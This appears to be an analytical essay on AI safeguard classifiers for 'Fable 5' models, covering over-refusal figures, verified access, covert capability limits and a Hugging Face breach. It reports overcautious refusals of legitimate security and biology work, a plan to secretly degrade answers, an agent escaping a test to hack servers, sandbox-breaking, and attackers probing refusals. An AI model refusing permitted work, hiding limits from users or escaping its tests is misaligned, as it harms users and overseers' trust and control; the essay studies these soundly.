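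Unlike the biology announcement, the system card reports recall. Fable 5.1's classifiers got a perfect score on Anthropic's set of harmful cybersecurity examples, so the new permissions don't seem to have created an obvious gap. However, a perfect score can't show how much room for error remains. Tests with active attackers are more informative. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could adapt to each block. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and succeeded on two dual-use queries and no harmful ones. A safety margin should produce roughly this pattern, with the few leaks close to the boundary.

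The remaining blocks appear to lower performance on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Opus 4.8 took over the cybersecurity tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. If chance played little part in the gap, the safeguards caused Fable to fail about one in twelve of the tasks that the model could otherwise have passed, even with this fallback.

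Nearly all of Fable 5.1's over-refusal now seems to come from its production classifiers. Anthropic tested the model without them on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. It refused none through the API and 0.34% with the Claude.ai system prompt, compared with 0.01% and 0.59% for Fable 5. Further safety training could therefore hardly reduce over-refusal on requests like these, and any large reduction has to come from changing the classifiers.

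Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early tests recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects account for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. For every 100 blocks with Fable 5.1, there would then be 45 with Fable 5.2, as cybersecurity blocks fell from 75 to 30 and biology blocks from 25 to 15. Biology's share would have risen from a quarter to a third.

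The classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research tasks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. As with the August update, the percentages are based on all blocks, including correct ones. The number of blocks also falls when people stop making requests, for example if a virologist gave up on Fable in June.

### Verified access

Better classifiers can't separate every harmful request from harmless ones, because some are worded identically. A company's security team and a criminal may both ask for a working exploit, but only the security team has permission to use it. Verifying users gives the safety layer information that isn't in the text of the request.

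Suppose 2% of the members of the public who send a particular request are attackers, but only 0.02% of the users Anthropic has vetted who send it are. Under the earlier assumptions, the layer should intervene when the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1%, so it should send the public's request to a weaker model and answer the vetted user directly. The two probabilities differ by about 4.6 logits, far more than the margin in the earlier example, and this shift doesn't require retraining the classifier.

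Anthropic runs two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program, for defensive security work, offered certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards in September, and Mythos was due to follow. A verified security tester therefore had to choose between Fable 5.1, which would block much of the job, and a less capable model that wouldn't. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed this programme with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants when Fable 5.1 came out. Anthropic says that by November it had expanded both programmes and organisations could apply through them for Mythos 5.2.

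Applicants have to pass vetting, and their work has to fall within the programme's purpose. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. A foreign university laboratory would have had to use the public model, with its public safety margin, even for an ordinary project. Students and independent researchers may also struggle to get access because they have no institution to vouch for them. The identity checks in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber place a similar burden on Codex users.

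Verification also creates a new risk, because an attacker who takes over a vetted account gets its looser safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Security product avoids some of this risk by restricting the task instead of the user. It uses Mythos to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches, which people then review. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use it without joining the cybersecurity programme.

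### Releasing early or waiting

The wide margin let Anthropic release the model weeks or months sooner. At the launch, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Most people never ask about exploits or viruses, so they get the full benefit of the better model while Anthropic narrows the margin in steps, as it did in August, September and November.

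According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but judged it too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release. Fable 5, which has similar capabilities, came out about two months later. Anthropic said in June that it had used the intervening months to make the safeguards robust enough, although they were "still stricter than would be ideal", which meant accepting false positives.

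One argument for waiting longer to release a model is that a wide safety margin hinders people in a few professions, including biologists, who are among those with the most to gain from a better model. Early release can also give users less access than expected. Fable 5 was available for three days before the suspension, which lasted almost three weeks and affected every user, including those who had never asked a security question.

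A more general argument is that a margin can't keep widening as models improve. If a missed request becomes ten times as harmful, a developer who wants to keep expected harm constant has to miss a tenth as many. In the invented example, cutting the miss rate from 2.3% to 0.23% raises the share of harmless requests flagged from 2.3% to about 12%. A second tenfold cut raises it to about 31%. Eventually the public version of the model becomes hardly usable in the affected fields, and only a better classifier will help.

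Anthropic's latest decision fits this reasoning. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches. It is consistent with the release three weeks earlier of Fable 5.2, which had far fewer blocks than its predecessor. A classifier that is good enough for one model can be too weak for the next, because each miss can do more harm when the model is more capable.

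CyberScoop reports a six-week release delay. But according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the six weeks refers to a separate decision to postpone training a new model by at least that long. Amodei tied the release pause to the quality of the classifiers rather than to a date. He also wants regulation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security improved to match. Such a rule would reduce the commercial disadvantage of waiting, since competitors would have to wait too.

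For now, each company decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic's general approach to safety, though not its classifiers specifically. He calls even the best practice that the company holds up to its rivals "still woefully inadequate". If companies published their classifiers' recall before and after each change, outsiders could judge whether the standard is high enough.

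## What users and developers experience

When a company reports fewer blocks, its figures measure how often the safety layer interrupts people but not how much each interruption bothers them. The annoyance depends partly on the content of the reply, and researchers can test this by showing people different replies to the same request.

### How people rate refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people in the United States. Each participant put eight neutrally worded requests to simulated chatbots and had an assigned motive for each one. Someone asking how to make fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to burn evidence of a crime. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five forms:

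- a full answer
- a partial answer, which stays general and doesn't mention that it leaves anything out
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that redirects the user to a safer topic
- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that."

Each participant rated four full answers and one reply of each of the other kinds on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the average ratings for those other kinds differed from the average ratings for full answers.

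| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with explanation | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with redirection | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

A full answer scored about 5.5 for satisfaction, and a direct refusal scored about 2. Adding an explanation to the refusal raised the score by less than a point, while a partial answer scored two points higher than a direct refusal.

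The user's motive affected satisfaction much less than the model's reply did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals than people with an innocent one. But summing the terms of their regression gives the opposite result for direct refusals, with satisfaction about 0.7 points lower when the motive was innocent. This makes more sense, since people with an innocent motive have better grounds to complain about being refused.

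Participants rated the partial answer slightly more transparent than the explained refusal, even though it hid the fact that something was missing. They never saw the full answer to the same question, so they were unlikely to notice the omission. A good rating for a partial answer therefore doesn't show that the user got what they needed, and a developer who relies on ratings may be tempted to hide limits. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a partial answer that stated what it left out.

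They also scored the replies with six models of the kind developers use to judge answers during training. These models often ranked the partial answer last among the four limited replies, which may be why the nine chat models in the study rarely gave one.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 US adults each rate replies to 18 questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, with or without a reason. Half of the remaining replies were correct and half were deliberately wrong. The participants were playing a role and saw one reply at a time, so the study can't show how people react to repeated refusals.

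When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they were frequent, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasons concerned missing or conflicting information, not safety. If the pattern carries over to safety overrides, explanations will help least for the users interrupted most often, such as a biologist whose questions the safety layer repeatedly flags.

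Participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Refusals did not make them trust the system's other answers more. Satisfaction ratings are a poor basis for choosing between refusing and rewriting, because a rewrite that introduces an error could still please users more than a refusal.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

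When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, users saw a notice if the cybersecurity or biology classifiers handed their request to Opus. But a paragraph in the 319-page system card described a different approach to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user.

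Anthropic planned to limit Claude Fable 5's capabilities covertly by changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or making small adjustments to its weights. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). According to the original system card, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the affected requests would come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

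Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The company's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that Anthropic was particularly worried about rivals in China.

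Researchers began objecting within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that gets less intelligent without him being notified is "categorically misaligned AI". He found the visible cybersecurity and biology classifiers frustrating but consistent, and asked why there wasn't also a visible classifier for requests about AI research.

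Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limits would make Fable less useful for work on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research.

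Within two days, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement to developers in which the company called its first choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. He would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Mowshowitz thought the company had legitimate reasons for the restriction but made a serious mistake in hiding it. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust.

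### The case for hiding a safeguard, and its costs

Anthropic also said in its statement that it had hidden the limits so it could release the model quickly "with very few false positives". It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can target a narrower set of requests.

In the earlier example of a safety margin, the developer lowered the threshold to catch disguised requests, which also flagged seven times as many harmless ones. But if the system doesn't show attackers whether a safeguard has acted, they will find it harder to learn which disguises work, and the developer may be able to keep the original threshold.

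This advantage is probably smaller against the people Anthropic had in mind. A company that trains language models can run the code Fable writes and compare it with another model's work. Such a company also knew to look for the limits, because Anthropic had announced them in the system card. A student or a small research group would have more trouble telling a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake.

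Each false positive can also do more damage when the safeguard is hidden. Suppose, hypothetically, that a hidden safeguard wrongly limits 100 of every million requests, and each affected user spends eight hours looking for a fault in their own work, for a total of 800 hours. If a visible safeguard wrongly limited 1,000 of every million requests, but each user needed only five minutes to send the request elsewhere, users would lose about 83 hours. A lower false-positive rate therefore isn't enough to justify hiding a safeguard.

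Users can't work around or report an error they don't know about, so the developer loses a useful source of information about false positives. People whose requests the safeguard never affects also have reason to doubt the model's answers. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would have affected 3 in every 10,000 requests, but anyone working on language models had to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. Lambert wrote that he couldn't trust the model in his own field.

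Changing a model while it runs can have side effects. Anthropic reports in its system card that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures. The launched version didn't increase the signs of distress Anthropic tracked in the model, but those signs don't measure whether the model's answers were correct.

Anthropic warned that making the limits visible might mean more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers. But by September it had measured few enough false positives in this category to justify charging for refusals. If that measurement is right, a visible safeguard became reasonably precise within about three months. Hiding the limits may have saved Anthropic time at launch, but it wasn't the only way to keep false positives low.

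### Security staff blocked during an attack

The best-documented harm to legitimate users is in cybersecurity. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code.

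The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own hardware, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company's systems. Hugging Face doesn't name the models that failed, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack, but adds that its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Bianco (2026) is more critical in *The safety penalty*, written for Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells security products. He argues that switching models delayed the response and that most organisations lack the expertise to do it at short notice. According to Bianco, the attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from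 a test in which its safeguards were deliberately switched off, so they didn't hinder it.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

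The rates varied widely by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

These refusals came from the models' learned policies, so the figures don't measure the effect of a safety layer. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, generic help as a refusal, which raises the refusal rates. The zero rate for log analysis contrasts with Hugging Face's experience, probably because ordinary logs contain little that looks like an attack, whereas Hugging Face's log was full of it.

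The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when a request already sounded risky, so the statement may not have caused the difference. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to remove the statement, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they reran only the refused requests, the rate could only go down, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

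Such statements are unreliable because an attacker can type them just as easily. This is another argument for verified access, which matters even more for AI agents. A person who is refused can reword the question or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might leave a system exposed and still report the task as complete.

### Biologists and the word "hello"

Most of the complaints from Fable 5's first days are anecdotes. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news report from June 2026, describes a user whose coding session triggered the safeguards when he had typed only "hello!". Another user complained that Fable wouldn't help edit the CV of an application security architect. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

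Journalists got similar results. Silicon Canals summarises tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which the question "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms were routed to Opus 4.8.

These reports can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people rarely post about the times a model works normally. They fit Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology questions at launch. Blocking the mitochondria question was therefore a deliberate false positive, and Fable probably answers it now, after the August update. The "hello" case is harder to excuse, because a safety margin for biology or cybersecurity shouldn't include greetings.

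Evidence from medicine is more limited. Reece (2026) quotes the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who complained that Fable often blocked even medical questions, but he isn't a doctor describing work with patients. The RareBench test, in which nearly every question about rare diseases returned a refusal, is stronger evidence. A doctor using medical software without a fallback might have received no answer.

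### Results that developers can't reproduce

A developer who sends the same request to Fable 5 twice may get answers from two different models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers had trouble telling which model had answered. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch as a separate log event instead of marking the answer, so testers had to search the logs and separate the tasks themselves.

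Even with complete logs, later test results may not match earlier ones, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. In Anthropic's own run of the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Someone repeating that test with the stricter July classifier could get a different refusal rate and score, even if Fable's weights hadn't changed. To explain the difference, they would need to know which model handled each attempt and which version of the classifier was running.

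Anthropic also required anyone using Fable 5 to let the company keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps the questions for its reasoning tests private, declined to run its verified evaluations on those terms.

Software between the developer and the provider can also hide a switch, so a developer may never see an override's label even if the provider labeled it correctly. Many companies use a gateway, a program that gives them one interface to several AI providers. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) found a gateway that sent requests to another provider after an error but still reported success. Another program turned off the safety filters on Google's Gemini models without recording the change. The researchers reported 26 problems publicly, and by 15 October the programs' maintainers had fixed seven.

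### What to tell the user

The more a safety layer reveals about an override, the more it helps both honest users and attackers, but not equally:

| What the user sees | What an honest user gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An uninterrupted conversation, but no warning that the answer is limited | No direct sign of whether an attempt worked |
| A generic refusal | A reason to look elsewhere | Confirmation that this attempt failed |
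| A refusal with a named category | An idea of what to reword, or which access programme to apply to | The name of the classifier that acted |
| A notice that another model answered | An answer, and a way to judge how far to rely on it | The same confirmation, plus the weaker model's answer |
| A way to appeal | A chance to have a mistake corrected | A chance to mislead the reviewer |

Attackers gain most when a provider shows a generic refusal instead of staying silent, because any visible refusal lets them try again until something works. Naming the category that triggered the refusal is much more useful to a person whose greeting or CV was blocked, and who has no idea what went wrong, than to someone who asked about a dangerous virus and can guess which classifier acted. A provider that already shows refusals therefore has little reason to withhold the category.

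Publishing the exact risk score would let an attacker see which rewordings lower it and so learn even from failed attempts. Most honest users would have no use for the number.

Labelling refusals by category also helps software. An agent that receives a labelled refusal can stop and alert someone, or send that part of the work to an approved model. If it receives only a written explanation, it may treat the refusal as the result of the task. When a fallback model answers, the developer needs both the category and the model's name to work out later why the quality of the output changed.

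An appeal could send the flagged exchange to a person or a more accurate classifier. In the earlier example of a million requests, the layer wrongly flagged 4,995. If one in ten of those led to an appeal, reviewers would have about 500 mistakes to correct, and each one could help train a better classifier. Attackers could appeal too, but they would have to explain themselves to a reviewer, which is slower and riskier than trying another wording.

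Even a fast appeal would be of limited use in an emergency. Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse the log while still responding to the break-in, so waiting a day for a reviewer would have been little better than a refusal. People in that position need verified access before the emergency begins, or another model they have already tested.
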